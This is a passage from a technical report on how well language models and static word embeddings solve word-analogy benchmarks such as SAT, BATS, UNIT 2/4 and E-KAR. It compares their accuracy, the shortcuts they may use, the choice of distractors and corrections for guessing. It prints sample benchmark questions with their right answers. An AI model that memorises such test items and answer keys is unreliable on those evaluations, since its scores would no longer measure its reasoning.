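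The "tuned" rows use the corrected perplexity. BERT did no better than fastText overall, even after tuning. On the SAT questions, tuned RoBERTa beat fastText by 5.6 points, or about 19 of 337 questions, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 15 to 17 points on U2 and U4 is much more convincing. Accuracy on these two sets generally fell as the questions got harder for people.

The high scores on the Google set are weak evidence of relational knowledge because a model could get nearly every question right by matching types. For Paris:France, the three wrong pairs are two capitals (Rome:Oslo), two countries (Germany:Canada) and a pair from another relation (Argentina:peso). Only the right answer pairs a capital with a country, so a model could choose it without representing which capital belongs to which country. The set doesn't include wrong pairs such as Rome:Spain, which would catch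 this shortcut. Even the PMI baseline got 57.4%, presumably because words like Rome and Oslo are only weakly associated.

SAT questions are much harder to answer by shortcut. The PMI baseline got 23.3% of them right, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Turney had earlier found that two other strategies did worse than guessing: always choosing the pair that occurs together most often scored 11.8%, and always choosing the rarest scored 16.8%. The question writers seem to have chosen the incorrect options to defeat these strategies.

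RoBERTa made six mistakes on the easiest questions, which were written for nine- and ten-year-olds. Asked for a pair like wrench:tool, it chose tree:forest over carrot:vegetable, confusing "part of" with "kind of". For hilarious:funny, it chose right:wrong over great:good, a pair of opposites instead of near-synonyms. Three of the six mistakes were more defensible, such as matching beautiful:pretty with brave:valiant.

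### The count-based method from 2005

The natural comparison for the SAT results is the system that counts the phrases joining two words, which uses no neural network. Turney, in *Measuring Semantic Similarity by Latent Relational Analysis*, described it in 2005. For the pair quart:volume, it works as follows:

1. The program looks up words similar to "quart" and "volume" in an automatically built thesaurus. From the resulting pairs it keeps the three that occur together most often in short phrases: gallon:volume, liter:volume and pumping:volume.
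2. It searches about 50 billion words of web pages, mainly from US academic sites, for phrases of up to five words that begin with one word of a pair and end with the other, such as "quarts in volume".
3. It turns the words in between into patterns, in which a wildcard can replace any word. The phrase "quart of spray volume" gives "of spray", "of *", "* spray" and "* *". The program keeps the 4,000 patterns that fit the most pairs.
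4. It builds a table with a row for each pair and two columns for each pattern, one per direction. For example, "in" joins quart to volume 4 times and volume to quart 10 times.
5. It gives more weight to patterns whose counts vary a lot between pairs, then compresses each row from 8,000 numbers to 300.
6. It compares two pairs by the cosine between their rows. With three variants each, there are 16 cosines for any two pairs. The program averages those that are at least as high as the cosine for the original words.

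For quart:volume, the average was 0.677 for the right answer, mile:distance, and 0.428 for the runner-up, friction:heat. The program got 210 of the 374 questions right and 160 wrong. It skipped four because the words of the query pair never appeared together in a short phrase, even after the program replaced one with a similar word. Counting each skipped question as a guess gives a score of 56.4%.

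The method uses more than direct co-occurrence, since quart:volume and volume:quart have different rows and the direction of the relation affects the result. The words that appear between a pair, such as "in" or "of", carry information about how the two are related. When Turney kept only the strongest patterns for each pair, accuracy stayed significantly below the full method's until he included about 300 of them.

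The next table compares the methods on all 374 SAT questions. A zero-shot prompt contains no solved examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot | 65.2% |
| GPT-3, one-shot | 59.1% |
| GPT-2, tuned on the same questions | 57.8% |
| US college applicants (estimate) | 57% |
| Turney's count-based method | 56.4% |
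| RoBERTa, tuned on the same questions | 55.8% |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 53.7% |
| fastText | 49.7% |
| PMI, ignoring the query | 23.3% |
| Chance | 20.0% |

The GPT-3 figures come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on far more text than Turney's program searched, yet it scored slightly lower when given no solved examples. The difference isn't meaningful, since the 95% confidence interval for Turney's method runs from 51.0% to 61.2%. The few-shot score lies above that interval, but the comparison is uneven because the solved examples also show the model what kind of task it faces. The tuned GPT-2 and RoBERTa scores are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the settings using the same questions they tested the models on.

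The figure for applicants is also rough, because it comes from their scores on the whole verbal section of the SAT, where analogies were only one kind of question.

Larger models still didn't beat the older methods. *RelBERT* applied the template method, with no tuning, to models of up to 30 billion parameters and to GPT-3. Flan-T5 XXL, a Google model with extra training on following instructions, scored highest on the SAT questions at 52.4%. GPT-3 scored 51.8%, OPT-30B 47.1% and RoBERTa-large 40.6%. None of these beat the 2005 method, although a RoBERTa model with further training on labelled word pairs reached 73.3%. On the Google set, fastText still beat every pretrained model.

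These results come from one way of using models from 2023 or earlier. The method needs the probability of every token, which OpenAI's interface didn't provide for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so researchers had to ask those models for an answer directly. Weak scores under the template method are therefore poor evidence of what current models can do.

### How much the settings matter

Ushio and colleagues tried six templates, from the plain "is to … as" to "The relation between … is the same as the relation between …". Each correction could take five values from −0.4 to 0.4, and β could take six. There were also eleven ways to use the valid orders and nineteen ways to use the invalid ones. Together these choices give more than 150,000 settings for the corrected perplexity. The researchers picked the best setting using as few as 24 questions, and 37 for the SAT.

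With so few questions, some settings will do well by luck. Tuning the PMI-style score lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on U4 from 44.0% to 38.7% and GPT-2's on U2 from 44.7% to 37.7%. Tuning worked much better for the corrected perplexity, which averaged 68.2% accuracy over the five sets with RoBERTa and 66.7% with GPT-2, compared with 60.2% and 53.2% for plain perplexity.

The best settings varied between question sets, and the best template varied between models. On SAT questions, RoBERTa did best when the score penalised words that were likely anyway, but BERT did best when the score rewarded them. Turney's method was far less sensitive to its settings. Changing the main ones one at a time moved the share of correct answers only between 53.5% and 57.8%, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

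Ushio and colleagues report that RoBERTa with plain perplexity got 42.4% of the 337 SAT test questions right and 49.6% of all 374. These two figures can't come from the same settings, because the model would have needed about 43 correct answers on the remaining 37 questions. The 40.6% that *RelBERT* reports for the full set is consistent with the lower figure.

This sensitivity weakens the claim that the models capture the relations. If a model's probabilities clearly reflected the relation between "note" and "music", rewording the template or slightly changing a correction shouldn't affect the results so much. The few published scores at the best settings are also weak evidence of how the method would do on a new kind of question, where nobody has tuned it.

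On the other hand, the settings contain nothing about particular words, so they can't teach a model that notes make up music. Since the gains from tuning the corrected perplexity carried over to questions the researchers had set aside, the useful information must already have been in the models' probabilities. That information could concern relations or something simpler, such as how similar the answer words are to the query words.

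Scores also depend on how the information is extracted from the model. The researchers also compared offsets between BERT's vectors for the words in a prompt, as is done with static embeddings. This method got 24.0% on the SAT questions and 28.2% on the Google set, barely above chance, while scoring sentences with the same model gave 41.8% and 88.8%. A low score from one method is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

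### Hiding one word of each answer

To test for simpler cues, Ushio and colleagues hid one word of every candidate and ran the masked models again, tuning them as before. The question above then becomes a choice between "word is to language as ___ is to music", "word is to language as ___ is to story" and so on. Without the head, the model can't compare how the two words of each candidate are related, so a model that relied only on that comparison should do little better than chance. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* gives these results:

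| Model | What it sees | SAT | U2 | U4 | Google | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Both words | 53.4% | 58.3% | 57.4% | 93.6% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa | Tail only | 38.6% | 37.7% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 54.5% |
| RoBERTa | Head only | 35.6% | 37.3% | 40.5% | 55.8% | 64.2% |
| BERT | Both words | 41.8% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 88.8% | 67.9% |
| BERT | Tail only | 31.8% | 28.1% | 34.3% | 72.0% | 62.4% |
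| BERT | Head only | 33.5% | 31.6% | 38.2% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| Chance | | 20.0% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Every score is above chance. The researchers conclude that the words in the right answer tend to be more similar to the query words than those in the wrong answers are. On the Google set, matching word types would explain much of the result. If the query is Paris:France and the model is given only tails, it can rule out Oslo and peso because they aren't countries, which leaves a 50% chance of picking the right answer from the other two options. With only tails, RoBERTa scored slightly above 50% and BERT scored well above it, so there must be other cues too.

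BERT's result on BATS is the strongest evidence against the claim that the models know the relations. BERT scored 67.9% when given the whole pair and roughly 63% when given only one word of it, so most of its accuracy on that set did not require the pair.

However, some of the accuracy with a hidden word may reflect relational knowledge rather than shortcuts. A model that represents the relation between "word" and "language" could use it to identify "music" as a good tail, since music also consists of smaller units. Subtracting this accuracy from the full score would then underestimate the model's relational knowledge.

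The SAT questions give the best evidence that the models capture relations between words. RoBERTa's accuracy was 15 to 18 points higher when it was given both words than when one was hidden. Direct co-occurrence probably doesn't explain this gain, because it does so badly on these questions. Word similarity isn't enough to explain it either. Turney's best similarity measure scored 35%, about the same as RoBERTa with one word hidden and well below its 53.4% with both.

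## How the wrong answers on offer change the result

Accuracy on a multiple-choice question measures how well a model separates the right pair from the wrong ones, so the score depends on which wrong pairs the test includes. Turney's *Domain and Function* (2013) shows this by adding wrong answers while keeping the questions and the method the same.

One SAT question gives lull:trust as the example, since one person can lull another into trust, and the right answer is cajole:compliance. Turney's simpler method compared the first words of the two pairs (lull with cajole) and the second words (trust with compliance), but ignored how lull relates to trust. It answered 50.8% of the 374 questions correctly. Turney then added a swapped version of every option, such as lull:compliance::cajole:trust, which raised the number of options from five to ten. The method compares the same words in both versions,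 so it gives them the same score and can only choose between them at random. Its accuracy fell to 27.5%.

A second method also required the words within the two pairs to be at least as close in topic as the words across them. With five options it scored 51.1%, almost the same as without this requirement, so that test could not distinguish a method that checked how the pairs fit together from one that didn't. With ten options it scored 47.9%.

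### Three kinds of wrong pair

Rezaee and Camacho-Collados (2022), in *Probing Relational Knowledge in Language Models via Word Analogies*, varied the wrong answers systematically for all 40 relations in BATS. If the example pair is Paris:France and a right answer is Rome:Italy, their three kinds of wrong answer are:

- a reversed pair, such as Italy:Rome
- two words of one type, such as Rome:Tokyo or Italy:Japan
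- a wrong partner of the right type, such as Rome:Japan

The researchers ran each test in two settings. In the trained setting, they put two pairs into the template "What Paris is to France, Rome is to Italy" and took RoBERTa's vectors for the four words. They trained a small neural network to judge from these vectors whether the analogy was true. Half of each relation's 50 pairs went into training and half into testing. The 25 pairs in each half combine to give 600 true analogies, and the researchers added as many false ones, so guessing scores 50%.

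In the untrained setting, RoBERTa was given one true pair and one false pair, and the pair whose sentence had the lower pseudo-perplexity counted as its answer. Chance accuracy is again 50%. For comparison, the researchers also tested fastText vector offsets in both settings.

| Wrong pairs | RoBERTa-large, trained | fastText, trained | RoBERTa-large, untrained | fastText, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
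| Reversed pair | 96.1% | 97.1% | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Two words of one type | 91.5% | 90.3% | 74.4% | 77.5% |
| Wrong partner | 78.6% | 69.3% | 86.5% | 65.7% |

RoBERTa and fastText do about equally well on the reversed-pair and type tests. RoBERTa is clearly ahead only on the wrong-partner test, by 9 points with training and 21 without. So whether a pretrained language model appears to improve on static embeddings depends on which wrong answers the researcher chooses.

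For many relations, a classifier can reject reversed pairs just by checking the type of each word, so RoBERTa's 96.1% on these pairs is weaker evidence that it captures direction than it appears. For example, a classifier that has learned that a capital comes first and a country second will reject Italy:Rome without using any link between the two words.

Rezaee and Camacho-Collados suggest that types alone may not explain the sense of direction, because RoBERTa did better on reversed pairs than on types for nearly every relation, including those whose heads and tails are similar kinds of word. For parts, for example, it scored 92.4% on reversed pairs and 78.1% on types. But the type test may be harder. A reversed pair has the wrong type of word in both positions, so checking either word is enough to reject it. In the type test, a pair such as Rome:Tokyo has the right type of head and Italy:Japan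 has the right type of tail, so the classifier must check both words.

The results for opposites add to the doubt. Antonymy is symmetric, so the relation itself gives a classifier no way to tell a pair from its reverse. Yet the trained classifier scored 90.0% on reversed pairs of gradable antonyms. It presumably picked up some regular difference between the words that BATS lists first and those it lists second, such as how common they are.

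### When the wrong partner is right

RoBERTa's 78.6% on wrong partners combines very different results for two groups of relations. It averaged about 95% on the 20 relations about word forms, such as student:students, and about 63% on the 20 about meaning. Word forms are easier because a model can reject a pair like student:houses from the spelling alone. These group averages are calculated from the paper's per-relation figures and differ somewhat from those in its summary table.

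| Relation | Example | Accuracy on wrong partners |
|---|---|---|
| Regular plurals | student:students | 98.8% |
| Capitals | Athens:Greece | 77.9% |
| Male and female | actor:actress | 73.9% |
| Members | player:team | 67.7% |
| People and occupations | Plato:philosopher | 64.3% |
| Parts | car:engine | 60.4% |
| Other hypernyms | plum:fruit | 56.2% |
| Hypernyms of animals | cat:feline | 47.5% |

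The below-chance score on animal hypernyms is weak evidence about RoBERTa. The researchers made the wrong pairs by giving a word another word's partner, and in a one-to-many or many-to-many relation that partner may also be right. Suppose 20 of the 25 animals in the test are mammals and "mammal" is the listed answer for each. A mammal given another animal's answer at random will get "mammal" 19 times out of 24. About 63% of the supposedly wrong pairs would then be right, and a model with perfect knowledge would score only 68%. The training examples would contain the same errors, so the classifier would also learn from contradictory labels.

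Rezaee and Camacho-Collados recognised the problem and recalculated the average without the affected relations, getting 68.5% for wrong partners across the six remaining encyclopedic relations. But the correction doesn't go far enough, because in four of the six a "wrong" partner can still be right by accident. Plato and Aristotle were both philosophers, several countries share a language, and a county can contain more than one city. The paper describes no step that removes such pairs. The fairest tests are therefore the other two relations, capitals and male–female words, with scores of 77.9% and 73.9%. These are well above chance, but a classifier that had reliable access to the facts about capitals should have done much better.

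The reversed-pair test has a similar flaw for symmetric relations, because couch:sofa is as good a pair as sofa:couch. This explains the scores of 70.1% for exact synonyms and 56.9% for antonyms with two values, such as up:down.

### What the untrained scores can mean

When the wrong answers paired a word with the wrong partner, as in Rome:Japan, RoBERTa scored 86.5% without further training and 78.6% with it. Rezaee and Camacho-Collados conclude that language models are better at comparing two pairs than at judging one. This is plausible, because to compare, the model only has to rate Rome:Italy as more likely than Rome:Japan, while the classifier has to learn from 25 pairs a cutoff that separates true from false for all the others.

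Among the relations about meaning, RoBERTa's lead over fastText was larger on those found in dictionaries (78.4% to 52.0%, with fastText barely above chance) than on encyclopedic ones (74.9% to 58.1%). RoBERTa must therefore contain information about which words belong together that fastText offsets lack.

That information could still come from direct co-occurrence. Rome appears near Italy far more often than near Japan, so a model that had learned only this would give "Rome is to Italy" a lower pseudo-perplexity than "Rome is to Japan". Offsets mostly reflect shared contexts, which are much less useful for matching capitals to their countries. The wrong-partner test therefore gives good evidence against matching types but hardly any against direct co-occurrence.

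The researchers checked whether word frequency explained the classifier's errors on wrong partners. They counted words in Wikipedia and a collection of books, which make up part of RoBERTa's training text, and took the harmonic mean of the two counts for each pair. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number, so a word that occurs 1,000 times and one that occurs 10 times give a value of about 20. They compared this value between pairs the classifier got right and pairs it got wrong, and found no significant difference for more than two thirds of the relations. The clearest exceptions were male-female word pairs and comparatives.

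This makes it less likely that the errors come from unfamiliar words, though a non-significant result is weak evidence when each relation has so few distinct pairs. The check does not test for direct co-occurrence, because it counts single words. Rome and Japan are both common, for example, but the check does not measure how often they appear together.

### Answering without options

A model can also complete an analogy without being given answer choices. *How to Query Language Models?* tested this on BATS by showing BERT several pairs with the same relation, then the first word of a new pair with a blank for the second. BERT could only have answered the 76.1% of questions whose missing word is a single token in its vocabulary. On those, BERT-large's first guess was right 30.6% of the time after 15 example pairs. Counting the other questions as wrong would lower this to about 23%.

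The same version of BERT scored 61.5% on the four-option BATS questions with plain perplexity, and 67.9% after tuning. GloVe also scored higher with four options, getting 68.7% when it chose among four pairs and 28.5% when it had to find the answer in its whole vocabulary, although the two studies may not have used the same GloVe vectors. Since both kinds of model gain around 30 to 40 points from having four options, most of the difference probably comes from the format.

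Guessing explains only part of the gain. A model that knew 30.6% of the answers and guessed the rest among four options would score 48%. If it could also rule out two of the three wrong options every time, it would score 65%, which is close to BERT's actual result. The options are often easy to rule out. *Can Language Model Understand Word Semantics as A Chatbot?* (2024) prints a BATS question with the example einstein:physicist and these four choices:

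- bee:larva
- schwarzenegger:napoleon
- pascal:mathematician
- locke:Confucius

Only one option pairs a person with an occupation, so a model can answer correctly without any information about Pascal's work.

Free completion also changes how models compare. BERT led GloVe by two points, but GloVe was scored on all the questions and BERT only on the ones it could answer. ALBERT-xxlarge, another masked model, beat both by a wide margin, though GloVe still did better on capitals and on UK cities and their counties. *Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used a measure that gives partial credit when the right word ranks near the top. On that measure, BERT had a strong lead on BATS, and GloVe performed about as well as GPT-2.

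When a test uses free completion, someone must decide which answers are right. Liu and colleagues compared recent models' answers to open questions with the answers people had given in Peterson's earlier study. For diary:person::biography:?, people had answered "author" and the models answered "subject". Both are defensible, since a diary is both by and about a person. Raters scored 1,869 answers that only models had given, and preferred 217 of them to the best human answer to the same question. For enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?, an answer key built from people's responses would have marked the models' "shock" wrong, but raters gave it 6.38 out of 7 and gave the best human answer, "chaos", 5.62.

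### Options that all go with the third word

Question writers can keep the answer options but make the wrong ones harder to rule out. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, used 872 Dutch analogies from an online learning platform for children. Each analogy has five possible answers, all associated with the third word. Young children are known to choose an associated word over the one that fits the relation. For horse:stable::chicken:?, they may say "egg" instead of "chicken coop".

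Eight language models did at least as well as children aged 7 to 12, and some came close to adults. When the researchers left out the example pair and showed only the third word, the models still solved most of the questions. So offering only associated options had not forced them to use the relation, presumably because the right answer was often the one most strongly associated with the third word.

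A better measure of difficulty is what Johnson and colleagues call distractor salience, which is the third word's similarity to the right answer minus its similarity to a wrong one. If the similarity of "chicken" to "coop" were 0.5 and to "egg" 0.6, the difference would be −0.1, and a model that relied on association would choose "egg". Earlier studies found that adults also make more mistakes on such questions, and children make even more. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, but that association doesn't fully explain why they outperform children.

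### Options that all have the right relation

In *From Prototypical to Relational*, Das and Balke (2025) took all four options from the same relation as the example pair. One question gives Washington:United States of America as the example and offers Seoul:South Korea, Moroni:Comoros, Kingstown:Saint Vincent and Ottawa:Canada. Every option is a capital and its country, so a model can't find the answer just by recognizing that relation.

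They made 1,210 such questions from 584 pairs and 20 relations, and looked for further links within each pair. London, for instance, is England's capital, its largest city and its financial centre. To list these links, they gave GPT-4.1 the Wikipedia sentences that mention both words. They then showed it small sets of the links and asked which mattered most and least for the pair. A link's score is the probability that GPT-4.1 picks it as most important minus the probability that GPT-4.1 picks it as least important, plus a constant that keeps the score positive.

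With no single obvious answer, they marked the questions in three ways:

- **Shared relations.** For each link that an option shares with the example, multiply its scores in the two pairs, and add up the products. If an option shares two links, with scores of 1.9 and 1.5 in the example and 1.8 and 1.4 in the option, the total is 1.9 × 1.8 + 1.5 × 1.4 = 5.52.
- **Similar contexts.** Compare the Wikipedia sentences that mention both words of each pair, and choose the option whose sentences are most like the example's.
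- **Typicality.** Choose the option whose words lie closest, in an embedding model, to the example pair and the name of its relation. This favours well-known pairs.

For Washington, the answer based on shared relations is Seoul, and the answer based on typicality is Ottawa. GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa. The table shows how often some of the models agreed with each answer key when given only the question. Guessing would score 25%.

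| Model | Shared relations | Similar contexts | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | 48.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.0% | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 41.8% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 39.8% | 41.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.1% | 34.8% | 39.2% |

Das and Balke conclude that the models rely much more on typical examples and similar contexts than on detailed relations, but they found that GPT-4 beat people by a wide margin on the SAT questions. Telling the models how to compare the relations helped only a little and not always. On shared relations, it raised Llama 2 70B's score from 22.1% to 31.2% but lowered Llama 3 70B's from 29.0% to 25.6%. The models' explanations of their choices often mentioned geography or culture and left out the links that decided the answer.

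Most of the models agreed with the typicality key far more often than chance, so their preference for well-known pairs seems real. Their low agreement with the shared-relations key is harder to interpret, because that key is questionable. Ottawa is arguably a better relational match for Washington than Seoul is, because Seoul is the largest city in its country and the other two are not. The key also favours pairs for which GPT-4.1 listed many links, because every shared link adds to an option's total. Phi, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, agreed with this key on only 7.1% of questions. A model with no relational knowledge should score about 25%, so this result suggests that the key systematically marks unpopular options as right.

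Das and Balke didn't report how people would answer the questions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores. They compared GPT-4.1's ranking of the links with that of seven experts for only 12 countries and their capitals, and found an agreement of 0.79. The study is therefore better evidence of what models prefer among several acceptable analogies than of whether they can recognise a relation.

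### Which distractor tests which explanation

Each kind of wrong answer works against some of the shortcuts from the start of this report but not others. The next table uses France:Paris as the example pair and Canada:Ottawa as the right answer, and the model is assumed to rely on only one shortcut.

| Wrong answer | Example | Would fool a model that uses | Would not fool a model that uses |
|---|---|---|---|
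| Pair from another relation | Canada:dollar | Direct co-occurrence | Matching types |
| Two words of one type | Canada:Japan | Only one word of each pair | Matching types |
| Reversed pair | Ottawa:Canada | Direct co-occurrence | Matching types |
| Random partner of the right type | Canada:Tokyo | Matching types | Direct co-occurrence |
| Closely associated partner of the right type | Canada:Toronto | Matching types, direct co-occurrence | A stored fact about Ottawa |

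Canada:Toronto is the most demanding of these wrong answers because Toronto is a city and appears with Canada very often. A wrong answer like this works only if its second word is at least as strongly associated with the first as the correct word is. Italy:Milan would be a poor choice, since a model relying on association would probably choose Rome anyway. Researchers can check the strength of association using co-occurrence counts from a large corpus, even when they can't see a model's training data.

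Because Rezaee and Camacho-Collados run their three tests separately, a model could pass all of them without representing any relation. It could reject reversed pairs by matching types and reject random partners by direct co-occurrence. Putting several kinds of wrong answer into one question makes this harder, but a model can still combine the two shortcuts. For France:Paris, it could look for a country followed by the city most associated with it. This works for most countries but fails for Canada, so a fair test needs many questions where the most strongly associated city isn't the capital.

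No set of wrong answers can rule out memory, because a model that has stored "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" will choose Ottawa over Toronto every time. To rule it out, researchers have to change the words in the question, for example by using invented countries, as Zhang and colleagues did.

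## Test sets graded by difficulty

Researchers can make the questions themselves harder in steps, rather than changing the wrong answers. A model that has learned only common pairs, such as capitals and their countries, should fail once the relations become abstract, while one with broader relational knowledge should get worse more gradually, much as people do. Exam questions suit this purpose because their publishers often sort them by the test takers' age or level.

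### Questions written for people

The Google set and BATS use a fixed list of well-defined relations. An exam question can use any relation its writer thinks of, and the reader has to work out which one it is. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* uses exam questions for this reason, and *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?* (2023) draws the same contrast between BATS and the analogies that psychologists give to people.

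Ushio and colleagues used three such sets. Turney and others collected the SAT questions in 2003, mostly from real tests. UNIT 2 and UNIT 4 (U2 and U4 in the earlier tables) come from an educational website that gives each question a difficulty level.

| Set | Questions | Levels | Options per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 374 | None | 5 |
| UNIT 2 | 252 | Nine, for US school grades 4 to 12 | 3 to 5 |
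| UNIT 4 | 480 | Five, from high-beginning to high-advanced | 3 to 5 |

The website puts the low-advanced level of UNIT 4 on a par with the SAT and the high-advanced level on a par with the GRE, the admission test for US graduate schools. These are some of the questions:

| Level | Example pair | Right answer | What the pairs share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIT 2, grade 4 | wrench:tool | carrot:vegetable | The first is a kind of the second |
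| UNIT 2, grade 4 | poor:money | tired:energy | The first means lacking the second |
| SAT | word:language | note:music | The first is a small unit of the second |
| Hardest levels | witness:testimony | generator:electricity | The first produces the second |
| Hardest levels | grouch:cantankerous | palace:ornate | The second describes a typical example of the first |

### Accuracy by level

Ushio and colleagues compared the tuned language models, fastText and the PMI baseline at each difficulty level of UNIT 2 and UNIT 4. Accuracy generally fell as the questions got harder for people.

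The trend is rough because each level has few questions. The UNIT 2 test has 228 questions for nine grades, or about 25 per grade if they are evenly spread. A model that gets 60% of 25 questions right could have a true accuracy from about 40% to 80%. For UNIT 4, with about 86 questions per level, the margin is about 10 points either way.

The models also failed on some very easy questions. RoBERTa, the best model on UNIT 2, got about 95 of the 228 questions wrong, including the six grade 4 questions mentioned earlier. If its mistakes had been spread evenly, each grade would have had 10 or 11, so RoBERTa probably did find the easiest grade easier. For poor:money, it chose hungry:water instead of tired:energy. Ushio and colleagues suggest that it treated "water" as a near-synonym of "food", which a hungry person lacks. For sick:health, it chose sad:emotion instead of scared:courage. They consider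 this choice reasonable because being sad is an emotional state, just as being sick is a state of health. So a wrong answer on an easy question can come from missing the relation or from seeing a different one.

### What makes a question hard

A difficulty level is based on how well people do on a question, and they may do badly because the relation is abstract or because the vocabulary is hard. A witness and a generator, for example, have nothing in common except that each produces something. The relation in grouch:cantankerous is simple, but a reader who doesn't know the word "cantankerous" can't recognize it. A model's accuracy could therefore fall on the harder levels because the words are rare, even if it handles the relations well.

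Questions are also harder when a wrong answer is close to the right one, as week:year is in the word:language question. More options make them harder too, because a guess is less likely to be right. Ushio and colleagues warn that their results for different levels aren't fully comparable because the number of options varies.

Johnson and colleagues separated some of these factors in their study of Dutch analogies for children. They cite earlier research that found adults make more mistakes when the two pairs come from distant subjects. For example, people find bowl:dish::spoon:silverware easier than wrench:tool::sad:mood, although both use the "kind of" relation. The researchers used Dutch word vectors to measure this distance for each question, as well as the distractor salience described in the previous section.

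Children and seven of the eight models made more mistakes when the pairs were far apart, and also when a wrong answer was more tempting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed neither effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o made about as few mistakes as Claude but still showed both effects, so Claude's high accuracy alone doesn't explain why it differed.

The type of relation mattered less. On the 302 analogies that the researchers could sort into "kind of", "part of" and cause and effect, most models did about equally well on all three. Gemini and RobBERT, a Dutch masked model, did better on "part of" than on "kind of", and GPT-3 did the reverse.

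### Correcting for guessing

The effect of the number of options is the easiest to remove. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance

and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

If a model scores 60% on a level with three options, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.33) / 0.67 = 0.40. If it scores 50% on a harder level with five options, the corrected score is (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.375. The raw score drops by 10 percentage points, but the corrected score drops by only 2.5.

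The three exam sets have different chance levels (20.0%, 23.6% and 24.2%), but they can be compared with the same formula. The table shows the results of applying it to the published scores.

| Model | SAT, raw | SAT, corrected | UNIT 2, raw | UNIT 2, corrected | UNIT 4, raw | UNIT 4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, tuned | 53.4% | 0.42 | 58.3% | 0.45 | 57.4% | 0.44 |
| GPT-2, tuned | 56.7% | 0.46 | 50.9% | 0.36 | 49.5% | 0.33 |
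| BERT, tuned | 41.8% | 0.27 | 44.7% | 0.28 | 41.2% | 0.22 |
| fastText | 47.8% | 0.35 | 43.0% | 0.25 | 40.7% | 0.22 |

After the correction, RoBERTa and BERT do about as well on the SAT as on UNIT 2, while GPT-2 and fastText do clearly better on the SAT. This is odd, because UNIT 2 starts with questions for nine-year-olds and the SAT was for college applicants. Difficulty for humans may rank the questions within one set reasonably well, but it doesn't predict how a model will do on another set.

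The correction assumes that a model either identifies the right answer or picks at random, but a model can often rule out some of the options. A model that always eliminated two wrong options out of five and picked at random among the other three would score 33%. The formula would convert this to 17%, even though the model had not identified any of the answers. The formula also fails when a model favors wrong answers over the right one, since the model can then score below chance.

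### Scientific analogies, metaphors and civil-service exams

*Scientific and Creative Analogies in Pretrained Language Models* introduced SCAN, a difficult set of 449 analogies between distant subjects. Each analogy belongs to a larger comparison. In the comparison between the solar system and the atom, the sun corresponds to the nucleus and a planet to an electron. In the comparison between an argument and a war, a debater corresponds to a combatant and the topic to a battleground. Words such as "debater" and "combatant" rarely appear together in text, unlike "Paris" and "France", so direct co-occurrence should help models much less than it does on BATS.

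The researchers gave the models sentences of the form "If A is like B, then C is like D" and asked for the last word. They scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a model 1 point if the right word is its top prediction, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and nothing if it is too far down the list. They then trained the language models on most of BATS and tested them again on SCAN and on the BATS pairs they had held back.

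| Model | BATS | SCAN | BATS, after training | SCAN, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.099 | 0.022 | | |
| GPT-2 | 0.098 | 0.057 | 0.384 | 0.022 |
| BERT | 0.207 | 0.044 | 0.592 | 0.019 |

Training on BATS roughly tripled BERT's score on new pairs from BATS and more than halved its score on SCAN. BERT probably learned the 40 relations in BATS and the kind of answer each one requires, since learning how analogies work in general should have raised its SCAN score. The low SCAN scores on their own are weaker evidence, because many metaphors have several good completions. For example, "soldier" would be a reasonable counterpart to "debater", but a short answer key may not include it.

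Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. *E-KAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects 1,655 analogy questions from China's civil-service exams and translates 1,251 of them into English. Each question has four options, and more than a third of the questions use three words instead of two. In tea:teapot:teacup, for example, the tea goes from the pot to the cup. One option, with passengers, a bus and a taxi, is wrong because passengers can go from either vehicle to the other. Another is wrong only because its words are in a different order.

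Many of the questions need specific knowledge. The right answer for oxygen:ozone is graphite:diamond, because the words in each pair name two forms of the same element. The wrong options, such as salt:sodium chloride, are also pairs of closely related substances, so a model can't find the answer by topic.

| Method | Google set | E-KAR, Chinese | E-KAR, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 25% |
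| fastText | 96.6% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| RoBERTa-large, no further training | 93.4% | 44.6% | 39.0% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on analogy questions | 96.9% | 50.1% | 46.7% |
| People | | 77.8% | 77.8% |

FastText got nearly every question in the Google set right but barely beat chance on E-KAR. RoBERTa without further training was slightly behind fastText on the Google set but well ahead of it on E-KAR. The human score is approximate because it is the average of three students' scores on a sample of 100 questions per language, but the gap of nearly 30 points is too large to be explained by sampling.

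Chen and colleagues labelled the relations in the questions and looked at where the trained RoBERTa model failed on the Chinese version. "Kind of" and "part of" were among its three worst relations, while it got two thirds of the questions about verbs and their objects right. Telling the model how the example words were related raised its score on the Chinese questions from 50.1% to 54.8%, and people's scores rose by a similar amount, from 77.8% to 83.3%. Since the model still got almost half the questions wrong, its main difficulty was recognising which option had the same relation as the example, not finding the relation in the example.

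Chen and colleagues also trained models to write out the reasoning for each question. They found that the models tended to fall back on a few common patterns, such as "term 1 is a term 2", whether or not the resulting statement was true. For oxygen:ozone, one model wrote that ozone is a kind of oxygen, and for salt:sodium chloride, that sodium chloride is a kind of salt.

### Larger models and people

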